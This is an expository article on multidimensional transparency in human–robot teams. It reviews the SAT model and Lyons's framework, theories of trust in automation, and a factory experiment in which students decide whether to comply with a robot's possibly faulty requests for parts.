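# Multidimensional transparency in human–robot teams and compliance with a faulty robot

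## Compliance, faults and kinds of transparency

Agent transparency is the information that a robot or software agent gives people about itself, its task, its surroundings or its view of its human partners. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, began studying it as machines started to make their own requests and recommendations. A supervisor in a factory or military unit may now have to accept or refuse a proposal that a machine has based on data the supervisor has never seen. Designers hope the right information will help the supervisor accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

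In a warehouse, a robot and a human worker might fill customers' orders at separate stations, with a conveyor bringing both of them parts from a main store. When the robot's station runs short of a part, the robot asks the team's supervisor to move some over from the human worker's stock, but it has not checked the main store. The request makes sense if the main store has also run out, but if the store holds a full bin of the part, the transfer needlessly depletes the human worker's stock. Simon, Guérin, Rauffet and colleagues (2023), in *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot*, built an experiment on this kind of situation. They call such a robot myopic because its requests may rest on partial information and may therefore be faulty. A request is sound if the full facts support it; otherwise it is faulty, even if it fits the robot's own data.

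### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means doing what the robot or adviser asks or recommends. Simon, Rauffet and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*, use the word to mean that the human agrees with the machine's proposition. They also treat compliance as a kind of objective trust. This helps explain why it is a popular measure, since experimenters can count acceptances without asking people how they feel.

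Research on alarms separates compliance from reliance. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, takes the distinction from Meyer and colleagues, who worked on alerts that are either on or off. Compliance is the degree to which operators act on an alert when it is present. Reliance is the degree to which they dare to take no precautions when it is absent. The warehouse supervisor who moves the parts because the robot asked is complying. A supervisor who never looks at the stock levels, assuming the robot would have raised any problem, is relying. Compliance can fall without reliance falling. If a robot asks for help far too often, its supervisor may learn to ignore the requests but still trust that silence means all is well.

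The field has not settled on its terminology, and Chen and colleagues try out a second usage for agents that give advice without alarms. In that usage, an operator who consults only the agent shows high reliance, even if the operator then rejects most of its suggestions. The alarm-based meaning is more common, and it is the one that fits the warehouse, where the supervisor has an explicit request to answer.

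Complying with a suggestion or overriding it can be right or wrong. Chen and colleagues pair the state of the automation with the operator's decision in a matrix, using labels from signal detection theory, the standard framework for judging how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and overriding one is a miss. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a false alarm, and overriding one is a correct rejection. "False alarm" here refers to the operator's mistake, not to an alarm from the machine. Across a supervisor's whole record, appropriate compliance means accepting sound requests and refusing faulty ones.

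The matrix has one more row, for an operator who overrides a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong action. In the warehouse, the supervisor might rightly refuse the transfer but then leave the robot idle for an hour, when the main store could have supplied the part in minutes. An experimenter who records only acceptance and refusal will score this as a correct decision.

### Random error, visible malfunction and partial information

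Studies of "faulty" robots cover several kinds of fault. When errors are random, nothing the supervisor can observe predicts them. Suppose the robot's counter misreads one bin in five at random. A supervisor who learns this error rate can use it to choose a general policy, such as accepting every request or double-checking every one, but still cannot tell which requests are wrong.

When a robot visibly malfunctions, for example by dropping a part or driving to the wrong station, its supervisor gets evidence about the machine. That evidence may have little bearing on the request at hand, since a robot that bumps into shelves may still count parts well. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) ran a home companion robot in a correct mode and a faulty mode and had it make several unusual requests. The faults lowered people's opinion of the robot's reliability but did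 not seem to make much difference to whether they complied.

When a robot has partial information, its faults follow a pattern. The warehouse robot's sensors and arithmetic are sound, and its request follows from its data, but the data leave out the main store. The request is therefore faulty exactly when the main store has the part, and a supervisor who knows about the gap can judge each request separately. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives a rescue example with the same structure. A robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. A person can steer the robot by hand for a while, but only if they know both how it locates the zones and that somebody has tampered with the ground sensors.

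If a robot discloses that it has not checked the main store, the supervisor still does not know what is there and has to open the stock system, send somebody to look, or guess. A supervisor in a hurry may well guess. How much the disclosure helps therefore depends on whether the supervisor can easily find the missing fact. An experiment on one type of fault is also weak evidence about the others, because somebody who is not bothered by a clumsy robot's malfunction might react differently when told that its latest request does not account for half the stock.

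### Why a compliance rate says little

Let r be the robot's reliability, meaning the share of its requests that are sound. Let c₁ be the share of sound requests that the supervisor accepts, and c₀ the share of faulty requests that the supervisor accepts. A decision is correct when the request is sound and the supervisor accepts it, which happens in r·c₁ of all cases, or when the request is faulty and the supervisor refuses it, which happens in (1 − r)·(1 − c₀) of all cases. Adding the two gives

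share of correct decisions = r·c₁ + (1 − r)·(1 − c₀)

The overall compliance rate is r·c₁ + (1 − r)·c₀, where r is the share of the robot's requests that are correct, and c₁ and c₀ are the rates at which people comply with correct and faulty requests. Accepting a faulty request raises the compliance rate but lowers the share of correct decisions, so the compliance rate does not measure decision quality.

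A supervisor's compliance rate can fall while their decisions improve, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a robot's requests are sound 80% of the time, so a supervisor who always complies is right 80% of the time. A supervisor who accepts 90% of the sound requests and 70% of the faulty ones is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. This supervisor can partly tell sound requests from faulty ones, but would do better by accepting them all. If new information on the screen changes the two acceptance rates to 85% and 30%, the supervisor is right 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 82% of the time, while overall compliance drops from 86% to 74%. An experimenter who recorded only compliance would see the supervisor rejecting more requests and miss that the decisions had improved.

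Under the same formula, selective compliance beats blind compliance when (1 − r)·(1 − c₀) is greater than r·(1 − c₁), that is, when the supervisor refuses more faulty requests than sound ones. At r = 0.8, the supervisor has to refuse faulty requests at more than four times the rate for sound ones. The first set of numbers has refusal rates of 30% and 10%, a ratio of only three. The second has rates of 70% and 15%, a ratio of nearly five, which is high enough. For a robot that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio rises to nineteen, so second-guessing a very reliable robot does worse than always complying unless the supervisor has excellent grounds for each refusal. For a robot that is right half the time, any ability to tell faulty requests from sound ones makes selective compliance the better choice.

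Matching the rate of acceptance to the machine's reliability, which researchers sometimes describe as the goal, is a poor target if taken literally. A supervisor who accepts 80% of requests from an 80% reliable robot, with no idea which are faulty, is right only 68% of the time. An overall compliance rate of exactly 80% is compatible with anything from 60% to 100% correct decisions. The supervisor is right 60% of the time after accepting every faulty request and refusing a quarter of the sound ones, and 100% of the time after accepting every sound request and no others. The important measure is the gap between c₁ and c₀, which a single overall rate does not show.

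The comparison so far treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they are not. In the warehouse, refusing a sound request leaves the robot short of a part, while accepting a faulty one takes stock from a colleague who may need it. Suppose the second mistake does twice as much harm as the first, and count the harm of the first as 1. The supervisor in the first example, with 78% correct decisions, then causes an average harm of 0.36 per request, while the supervisor who always complies causes 0.40, despite making more correct decisions. Reporting the share of correct decisions is therefore more informative than reporting compliance, but it still involves an assumption about how harmful each mistake is.

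The mix of requests in a study also matters. If every request is faulty, the study measures only c₀. A display that makes people suspicious of everything would score very well in such a study, but it could ruin performance in a warehouse where most requests are sound.

Similarly, Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. A later paper by Chen and another group of co-authors, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes well-calibrated trust as complying with the agent's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. By that description, gaining operators' trust is not enough to show that a display works.

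### Three levels of disclosure

The experiments use two models to organise the many things the warehouse robot could report to its supervisor. One is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a changing environment. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995: perceiving the basic elements, comprehending what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model applies these levels to what an operator needs to know about a machine.

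At level 1 the agent gives its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. A map display for unmanned vehicles might show a possible route as a dashed line that becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. Level 2 adds the reasons for the proposal and the constraints that shaped it. Chen and colleagues describe a display by Kilgore and Voshell in which the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see from its faint icon that it lacks the right equipment. Level 3 covers predictions, such as the expected outcome and the likelihood of success, and their uncertainty.

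Endsley's levels build on each other, because a person cannot comprehend what they have not perceived. The SAT levels are also numbered, but the model does not require each to build on the last. In the words of the 2014 report, they "are simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasons. The 2018 paper goes further and calls the levels independent. Experimenters have nevertheless tended to add them cumulatively, comparing displays with level 1, levels 1 and 2, and all three. A difference between the last two displays shows what predictions add for someone who already has the reasons, but not whether predictions would have worked as well without the reasons.

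The boundaries between the levels are also less clear than a diagram suggests. The 2014 report lists the history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The most important disclosure in the warehouse experiment, that the robot has not checked the main store, could also fit either level. In the report's example of a robotic squad member, a notice that the agent lacks some piece of information belongs to level 2, as part of the agent's reasoning about its own reasoning. The warehouse experiment counts the disclosure as level 3, which makes sense if it is treated as uncertainty about a forecast shortage. Two studies that both claim to test "level 3" may therefore have shown people rather different information.

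### What the information is about

Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, started from what the information is about rather than its depth. By his account, earlier researchers had each studied only one piece of the topic. Kim and Hinds (2006) had equated transparency with understanding why a robot behaved unexpectedly, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) with knowing how reliable a system is, and Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) with knowing how it tends to err in a given context. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), a short review of work in which people and robots share control, reported that the term still had several meanings.

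Lyons's framework has two halves. Robot-to-human transparency is information about the robot and its view of the world, and he divides it into four models:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it will generally behave towards people, including whether it might ever override an instruction.
- The task model covers the current job, the robot's progress and its capabilities in the present conditions. A search robot might report that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, so that the supervisor can send a human party instead.
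- The analytical model covers the principles by which the robot reaches its decisions, as in the example of the satellite images and the ground sensors.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits.

Robot-of-human transparency shows what the robot has registered about the people in the team. The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the human, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers people's mental workload, emotions and physical condition.

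Most of Lyons's examples for the human state model involve one person and one machine. A car detects that its driver is tired and warns the driver, or a robot detects that its operator is overloaded and offers to do more of the work. The warehouse robot extends the idea by reporting on a third person, the colleague whose parts it needs, and the supervisor may have no other source for that information. Being told that you are tired differs from learning that someone elsewhere in the building is overloaded, so results from one setting may not hold in the other.

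Lyons also expects people to learn some of this information through training, since an operator needs to understand the robot's purpose and how it reasons well before any particular request arrives. He warns researchers to be cautious about studies in which novices use a robot only briefly, because a deeper understanding of the robot could change how people rely on it. The warning applies to much of the experimental work on compliance, where participants are often students who first use the system on the day of the experiment.

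The two models have since become more similar. The 2018 SAT paper cites Lyons's teamwork dimension, extends the original model to cover roles and responsibilities, and recommends that information flow in both directions. In the warehouse, a supervisor could then tell the robot that the main store is full, and the robot could withdraw the request.

### Crossing levels with subjects

Levels and subjects are separate choices, so a designer can combine them. The table combines them for the warehouse robot, using invented examples. It leaves out the intentional model, which stays the same from one request to the next.

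| Subject | Level 1: state and proposed action | Level 2: reasons and constraints | Level 3: predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (robot-to-human) | Filling an order; requests six parts from the colleague's station | Four parts in stock, ten needed | With the six parts, the order will be ready in ten minutes |
| Analysis (robot-to-human) | A stock comparison triggered the request | The comparison sets the station's stock against its open orders | The predicted shortage may be wrong, because the comparison omits the main store |
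| Environment (robot-to-human) | The conveyor is running | Other deliveries limit its capacity | A queue is likely within the hour |
| Division of work (robot-of-human) | The colleague handles the urgent orders | Urgent orders need checks by a person | The colleague will need the same part this afternoon |
| Colleague's state (robot-of-human) | Busier than the robot | Three orders are due at once | A transfer would probably delay two of them |

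Experiments have covered very few of these cells. The warehouse study varied what the robot disclosed about its analysis and about the human colleague's workload. A later study by Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) refers to "environmental projections", which would belong in the environment row at level 3.

Transparency is "multidimensional" when the information comes from more than one row. A robot could explain its stock comparison in great detail at all three levels and still tell the supervisor nothing about the colleague. One short line about the colleague's workload would add a second dimension with hardly any extra reading. This matters in practice because Chen and colleagues, like Lyons, caution that more information on a screen means more to process and can confuse the user.

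Experiments that vary only the level of transparency can blur the distinction between level and subject. The 2018 SAT paper describes a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its simplest display, level 1, already showed the robot's location, its resources, its picture of the surroundings and its reading of what its human teammates were doing, so it covered task, environment and human state together. Adding levels 2 and 3 to such a display tests depth of explanation, but cannot show which subject was responsible for any effect.

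The table's environment row also lacks the number of parts in the main store, which would settle the warehouse request. No designer can add this number, because a robot that had it would not have made the faulty request. A myopic robot can at most show where its data ends, as the last cell of the analysis row does.

Information about the robot's analysis helps the supervisor judge whether the request is sound. Information about the colleague mostly concerns the downsides of a transfer, and it may make the supervisor more likely to refuse whether or not the request is sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that learning the colleague is busy lowers c₁ from 0.9 to 0.7 and c₀ from 0.7 to 0.5. With the 80% reliable robot, overall compliance falls from 86% to 66%. The share of correct decisions also falls, from 78% to 66%, whereas in the earlier example decisions improved as compliance fell.

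The colleague's workload could reasonably count among the full facts. If the main store is empty but a transfer would wreck three urgent orders, perhaps the request was never sound and the supervisor who refuses it has made no mistake. An experimenter has to decide before the first trial whether soundness depends on the stock alone or also on the colleague's workload, because the same refusal is an error under the first rule and good judgement under the second.

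## How information could change compliance

An experimenter who gives supervisors new information and counts their acceptances does not observe how the information affects their decisions. Theories of trust in automation offer possible explanations. They provide some evidence, because researchers built them from experiments on cockpits, alarms and process plants, and later experimenters can use them to decide which patterns to look for. But researchers cannot use them to predict how large an effect will be in a warehouse, and a change in compliance that fits a theory may still have another cause.

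### From message to decision

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. They borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which information shapes beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Lee and See use "reliance" broadly for that behaviour, so their chain covers compliance too.

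In the warehouse, the robot might disclose that it has not checked the main store. The supervisor reads this, comes to believe that some requests are mistaken, trusts the latest one less, decides to refuse it and does so. Any of these steps can fail. A busy supervisor may not take in the message, and one who has just seen ten good requests may believe it but trust the robot as before. Lee and See also list workload, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence, alongside trust, as influences on the intention. If four supervisors in five notice the message, half of those trust the robot less, and half of those refuse as a result, the message changes only one decision in five. An experimenter could therefore find a clear drop in trust but little change in compliance.

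Self-confidence can change how people respond to the same evidence. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. A supervisor who knows the stock well might likewise react more strongly to a robot's mistake than a newcomer would.

Lee and See's scheme bases trust in automation on three kinds of information: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). The disclosure about the main store is process information, while a record of the robot's past mistakes would be performance information.

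Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and divided trust into three types by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. A single message is unlikely to change someone's disposition, and disposition may not predict vigilance well. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

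The warehouse researchers focus on signal trust and perceived risk. Signal trust is trust in the robot's individual messages, which the supervisor develops from how reliable the robot seems and the reasons it gives. Perceived risk is how serious the supervisor thinks the consequences of the decision could be. The researchers place perceived risk within situational trust, whereas Lee and See keep it separate from trust. Lee and See's approach seems clearer, because a supervisor can be sure that the robot's facts are right and still refuse a transfer that would overwhelm a colleague.

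### An experiment on trust and risk

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested how trust and risk combine. Their 88 participants, half in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group, carried out a flight task while dealing with a signalling system. Some had a system prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses, and everyone used their system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Participants rated their trust in the system's performance, process and purpose. The false-alarm condition is closer to the warehouse, since a faulty request also calls for unnecessary action.

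More false alarms changed compliance but not reliance, and more misses changed reliance but not compliance. Earlier researchers had explained this kind of split by two types of trust, one in the system's signals and one in its silence. Chancey and Handley tested this explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured variable. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured the view that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. They argue that trust matters only when something is at risk and the operator faces a salient choice. An alarm makes the choice more obvious than silence does.

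When Chancey and Handley analysed the three bases of trust separately, they found that ratings of purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance and ratings of process mediated an indirect effect on reliance, but both only in the high-risk group. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), traces these effects back to participants' views of the system's performance, which came before their views of its process and purpose in the sequence.

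The pattern can be written as an equation, with T for signal trust and R for perceived risk:

log-odds of complying = a + b·T + d·R + e·T·R

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing. One more unit of trust changes them by b + e·R. If b is near zero and e is positive, trust has little influence when the stakes are low and a great deal when they are high, which is roughly what Chancey and Handley found. The sign of d depends on whether the danger comes from complying or refusing. The dissertation refers to the risk of not depending on the system, as when a pilot ignores a genuine warning, and that kind of risk should increase compliance. In the warehouse, the danger may come from complying, because the transfer takes parts from a colleague, so perceived risk should reduce compliance.

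The experiment gives only moderate support to this model. The experimenters divided each risk group of 44 people again by type of error, and an effect that appears in one small group but not another is weak evidence that the groups differ. They varied the system's errors but not its explanations, so their results bear on how trust affects compliance, but not on how messages affect trust.

The researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it, so some other attitude could have changed along with it, which weakens the mediation analysis. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, Chancey (2013) concluded that other variables might predict people's responses better. Chancey also noted that several studies that took account of the order of events had failed to confirm trust as the mediator. The thesis includes a warning against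 defining trust as a type of behaviour, as researchers do when they treat compliance as objective trust. Trust then leads to compliance by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

### Information calibrates trust

On this account, accurate information calibrates trust by bringing it into line with the machine's capabilities. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust, and specificity, so that trust varies with the particular function or moment.

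Calibration alone changes the general level of compliance. A supervisor who learns that the robot is less reliable than it seemed should accept fewer requests, both sound and faulty. If the supervisor's trust also varies with how reliable the robot is at each moment, compliance with faulty requests should fall while compliance with sound ones holds steady or rises.

Lee and See cite cases in which information about reliability helped people. Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft positions was not fully reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. Participants in a signal detection task gave more weight to reliable sources when experimenters used brightness to show how reliable each source was. In both cases, though, people had other information to turn to, which a warehouse supervisor with no view of the stock does not have.

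The timing of information also matters. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) proposes calibrated trust as a benchmark for the information drivers receive about automated driving, including tutorials and user guides. A tutorial can set the right general level of trust, but it can help with a particular decision only if it also teaches people to recognise situations where the machine performs badly.

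### Each kind of information takes its own route

Information about the robot's analysis could affect signal trust, while information about the colleague could affect perceived risk. If the robot reported both a gap in its analysis and an overloaded colleague, supervisors would then have two reasons to refuse. If it reported the gap but said the colleague had little to do, the two messages would have opposite effects on compliance. An experimenter might then see no change and wrongly conclude that neither message had any effect.

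Under this account, compliance should change for sound and faulty requests alike, unless one of the messages helps the supervisor tell them apart. The supervisor in the earlier example accepts 90% of sound requests and 70% of faulty ones. If each reason to refuse halves the odds of acceptance, the two reasons together lower these rates to 69% and 37%. The gap widens from 20 to 32 percentage points, but the supervisor is no better at telling the requests apart, because the odds of accepting a sound request are still 3.9 times the odds of accepting a faulty one. If the robot is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions drops from 78% to 68%.

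Chancey and Handley's result suggests the two routes may also interact. If trust matters more under high risk, the robot's admission should reduce compliance most when the colleague is overloaded. An experiment that varies both messages independently can test this.

There is less direct evidence for separate routes. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor found that people's trust in a decision aid was affected by how reliable they thought it was and by seeing its algorithm, either as text or as a diagram. Different kinds of information can therefore each affect trust, but this does not show that a message about risk would change compliance without changing trust.

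### More information overloads or persuades people

Detailed pictures and other presentation features can make information seem authoritative without showing whether it is correct. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. More realistic images also increased people's reliance on a system that pointed out possible targets. They also report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy.

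If explanations persuade in this way, supervisors should comply more with both sound and faulty requests. A good robot's display could also increase compliance by calibrating the trust of supervisors who had underrated the robot, so a study of good robots cannot separate persuasion from calibration. Studying a poor robot can distinguish the two, because accurate information about it should reduce compliance if the display calibrates trust and increase compliance if the display mainly persuades.

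The effect of overload is harder to test because its direction depends on the supervisor's habits. A supervisor with too much to read may fall back on accepting every request or refusing every request. Either way, the supervisor uses less of the information that could separate sound requests from faulty ones, and may miss a line about the unchecked store among ten others. Lee and See advise matching the amount of information to the time available. They also report that people with several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Researchers repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and rarer failures and found the same, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

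### Experience outweighs messages

A supervisor who has watched a robot for a month may not care much how it describes itself. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues call high performance the most important aspect of trust in a machine learning model, but this is a premise of their study, not a finding. Lee and See report in their review that trust depends heavily on a machine's worst behaviour, and that poor early performance continues to lower trust after reliability improves.

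Lee and Moray, in work that the review describes, modelled trust as something that adjusts gradually to events. Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. In the simplest model of this kind, trust after n requests is

T(n) = P + (T₀ − P)·e^(−n/τ)

Here T₀ is the trust created by the robot's description of itself, P is the level of trust that its performance supports, and τ sets how quickly people learn. If τ is five requests, only about 14% of the initial difference between T₀ and P remains after ten requests. The effect of messages on compliance should therefore appear early and then fade. Because trust reflects the robot's overall track record, a run of mistakes should lower later compliance with both sound and faulty requests, and a run of successes should raise it.

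Some findings go against this account. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an article on imperfect automation, people may also keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The account also assumes that supervisors find out whether the transfers were necessary. Without that feedback, they learn nothing about the robot's accuracy, so an experiment that doesn't provide it cannot test the account.

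### A general limit and a faulty request

All four accounts have to deal with a peculiarity of the warehouse disclosure. "I did not check the store" is true of every request, sound or faulty. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a belief, makes the consequence exact:

odds that the request is sound, after the message = odds before × P(message | sound) / P(message | faulty)

A message that accompanies every request is equally likely with sound and faulty requests, so it does not help identify the faulty ones. Suppose instead that a warning appears with 10% of sound requests and 60% of faulty ones, making it one sixth as likely with a sound request as with a faulty one. If the robot is right 80% of the time, the warning lowers the odds that a request is sound from 4 to 0.67, which is a 40% chance.

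Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, give examples of both kinds of message from a simulated scout robot that checks buildings for danger. The robot can disclose a general limit, that its image processing will miss armed gunmen 30% of the time, or state that it is 78% confident in its assessment of one café. In their experiment, a robot with a faulty camera stated lower confidence in its wrong assessments when its other sensors conflicted with the camera. The warehouse robot has no second source to check against. Its data are consistent whether or not the main store has the part, so its stated confidence could be just as high for a faulty request as for a sound one.

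Disclosing a general limit can still help a supervisor who had assumed that the robot checked everything. If accepting a sound request has a benefit of 1 and accepting a faulty one has a harm of h, a supervisor who gives each request a probability p of being sound should accept when p is greater than (1 − p)·h. If the disclosure lowers p from 0.95 to a more accurate 0.6, accepting everything is still the best policy without further information when h is 1, but refusing everything is better when h is 2. In the second case, the disclosure improves the supervisor's overall policy, although the supervisor still can't tell which requests are faulty.

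The larger gain comes from checking. When accepting is the better default, looking in the store saves (1 − p)·h on average, before subtracting the effort of the check. If h is 1 and the effort is 0.1, a supervisor who puts p at 0.95 expects to save only 0.05 and will not check. At 0.6, the expected saving is 0.4, so checking is well worthwhile. Once the supervisor looks, compliance can rise to 100% for sound requests and fall to zero for faulty ones, even though the robot's message was the same for both.

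A supervisor who cannot check the robot's request may still know something that the disclosure makes relevant. For example, if a large delivery of the part reached the main store that morning, a request made without counting the store's stock is probably faulty. Lee and See report that people will use faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one.

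Vague wording may weaken all these benefits. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found that people deciding whether to trust another person gave more weight to stated odds when the odds were precise. If the same is true of trust in robots, which it may not be, a supervisor would respond more to a notice that the main store had the part in four of the last ten requests than to one saying only that the robot had not looked.

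## The factory experiment with a short-sighted robot

A robot's account of its own analysis may change signal trust, while news about a colleague may change perceived risk. Experimenters can tell these effects apart only by varying the two kinds of information separately. *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot* describes an exploratory experiment that did this. Fifty-three engineering students played the warehouse supervisor and repeatedly decided whether the robot could have parts from its human colleague's stock.

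The experiment was part of HUMANISM, a French research project on cooperation between people and machines in flexible factories. ANR, the French national research agency, lists the paper among the project's publications. According to *HUMANISM*, a project page from the Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France, the project ran from 2017 to 2021, with ANR as its main funder and an overall amount of €310,000. The project studied self-organising production systems, which can behave in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways. Its members wanted to design support that would help people follow what such a system was doing and make decisions about it. They planned to test their ideas on a cobot (a robot that works alongside people), a patrol of mobile robots and a patrol of "intelligent products". These systems differ in how closely they work with people, how predictable they are and how well they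 communicate. The order-picking experiment used the cobot, so its results may not carry over to a fleet of mobile robots.

In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), Rauffet, one of the experimenters, had already asked the questions behind the design, namely which combination of robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency works best, and whether combining them benefits trust and team performance. Rauffet was concerned that some people trust a machine blindly, because it has worked well for them or because they no longer understand the situation, while others become so suspicious that they stop using it. A display that simply lowers compliance could correct blind trust but cause excessive suspicion.

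Rauffet also expects problems when a machine tells operators about their own condition. An operator told they are overloaded may think the machine is wrong or resent the message. The factory robot avoided this problem because it reported on a colleague, not on the supervisor.

### Six displays

The students, 17 women and 36 men with an average age of 21, all specialised in industrial engineering. The robot regularly warned that it might run out of a part and asked for a transfer from the colleague's station, without checking the main store. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable its requests were.

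They varied what the robot disclosed about its analysis and what it disclosed about the colleague, which gave six displays.

| | No workload information | Colleague less busy than the robot | Colleague busier than the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit hidden** | The robot warns of a shortage. The supervisor may assume that it has checked the main store. | The same warning, plus news that the colleague has less to do | The same warning, plus news that the colleague has more to do and that a transfer may disrupt the work |
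| **Limit disclosed** | The robot adds that it has not taken the main store into account. | The disclosure, plus news that the colleague has less to do | The disclosure, plus news that the colleague has more to do and that a transfer may disrupt the work |

Every display included the shortage warning, which the researchers class as level 2 of the SAT model because it gives a reason for the request. The experiment therefore cannot show whether giving a reason affects compliance, only what happens when a supervisor who already has the robot's reason also learns about its blind spot or about the colleague.

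Repeating the rounds also complicates the comparison between hidden and disclosed limits. The robot never checked the main store, so a supervisor who read about this limit in one round could remember it in the next, when the display left it out. Unless the order of the rounds or the instructions prevented this, the experiment would underestimate the effect of disclosure. News about the colleague's workload changed between rounds, so remembering old news would affect that comparison less. If workload information had a larger effect, the design could be part of the reason.

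### The effect of a busier colleague

Supervisors accepted more requests when the robot gave no workload information than when it reported that the colleague was busier. The odds ratio was 8.47 (p < .001), so the odds of accepting were about eight and a half times as high without the information. This does not make acceptance eight and a half times as frequent. The equivalent change in percentages depends on where the supervisor starts:

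| Acceptance when the colleague is busier | Acceptance with no workload information |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 97% |

The figures on the right follow from the odds ratio and the assumed rates on the left. At 50%, for example, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 8.47 gives 8.47 to 1, or 89%.

Even these conversions overstate the change in the group as a whole. The researchers used a logistic regression that gave each participant a personal baseline, because some people accept more readily than others. Its odds ratio describes the change for one supervisor. The group average changes less because people who nearly always accept or nearly always refuse have little room to change. If the personal baselines had a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, a group that accepted half the requests with a busier colleague would accept about 83% without the workload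 information.

The effect is still large. Because p is below .001, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 8.47 would start no lower than about 2.4. An odds ratio of 2.4 would raise a supervisor's acceptance rate from 50% to about 70%.

The abstract attributes this result to adding robot-of-human transparency to robot-to-human transparency. But the supervisors were responding specifically to bad news about a colleague's workload. Suppose they accept 70% of requests with no workload information, 90% when the colleague is less busy and 50% when the colleague is busier. If both kinds of news are equally common, supervisors who receive workload information also accept 70% of requests overall. The information changes which requests they accept, but not how many. To measure the effect of transparency on compliance, the experimenters would have to compare acceptance without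 workload information to average acceptance across both kinds of news, weighted by how often each occurs in a real warehouse.

The student participants may also have taken the message as a hint that the experimenter expected them to refuse, because the robot reported that its colleague was busier and then asked for the colleague's parts. A working supervisor would have stronger reasons to keep the robot supplied, such as a delivery deadline, but would also have to face the colleague afterwards, so the effect on a real factory floor could be smaller or larger. Simon and colleagues later found that predictions about the environment lowered compliance when the situation was highly critical, which supports the direction of the effect.

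Rauffet offers prospect theory as a possible reason why bad news might weigh so heavily. In this account of how people choose under uncertainty, losses count for more than gains of the same size. Rauffet suggests that a machine could correct misplaced trust by stating the possible gains and losses and by explaining how likely it is to be right. The workload message fits the first proposal, and the disclosure about the main store fits the second. If supervisors see the transfer as a loss to the colleague and a gain to the robot, they may refuse transfers that would save time overall.

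### Disclosing the robot's limit

Compared with the display that hid the robot's limit and reported that the colleague was busier, the odds of accepting were 7.29 times as high when the robot disclosed its limit and reported that the colleague was less busy (p < .01). They were 2.5 times as high when it disclosed its limit and gave no workload information (p = .08).

The odds ratio of 7.29 doesn't show whether a robot's openness about its limits raises supervisors' compliance, lowers it or has no effect, because the news about the colleague changed along with the disclosure. If replacing a busier colleague with a less busy one multiplies the odds of compliance by 20, the disclosure must have cut them to about a third to give 7.29. If the change of colleague only triples the odds, the disclosure must have more than doubled them.

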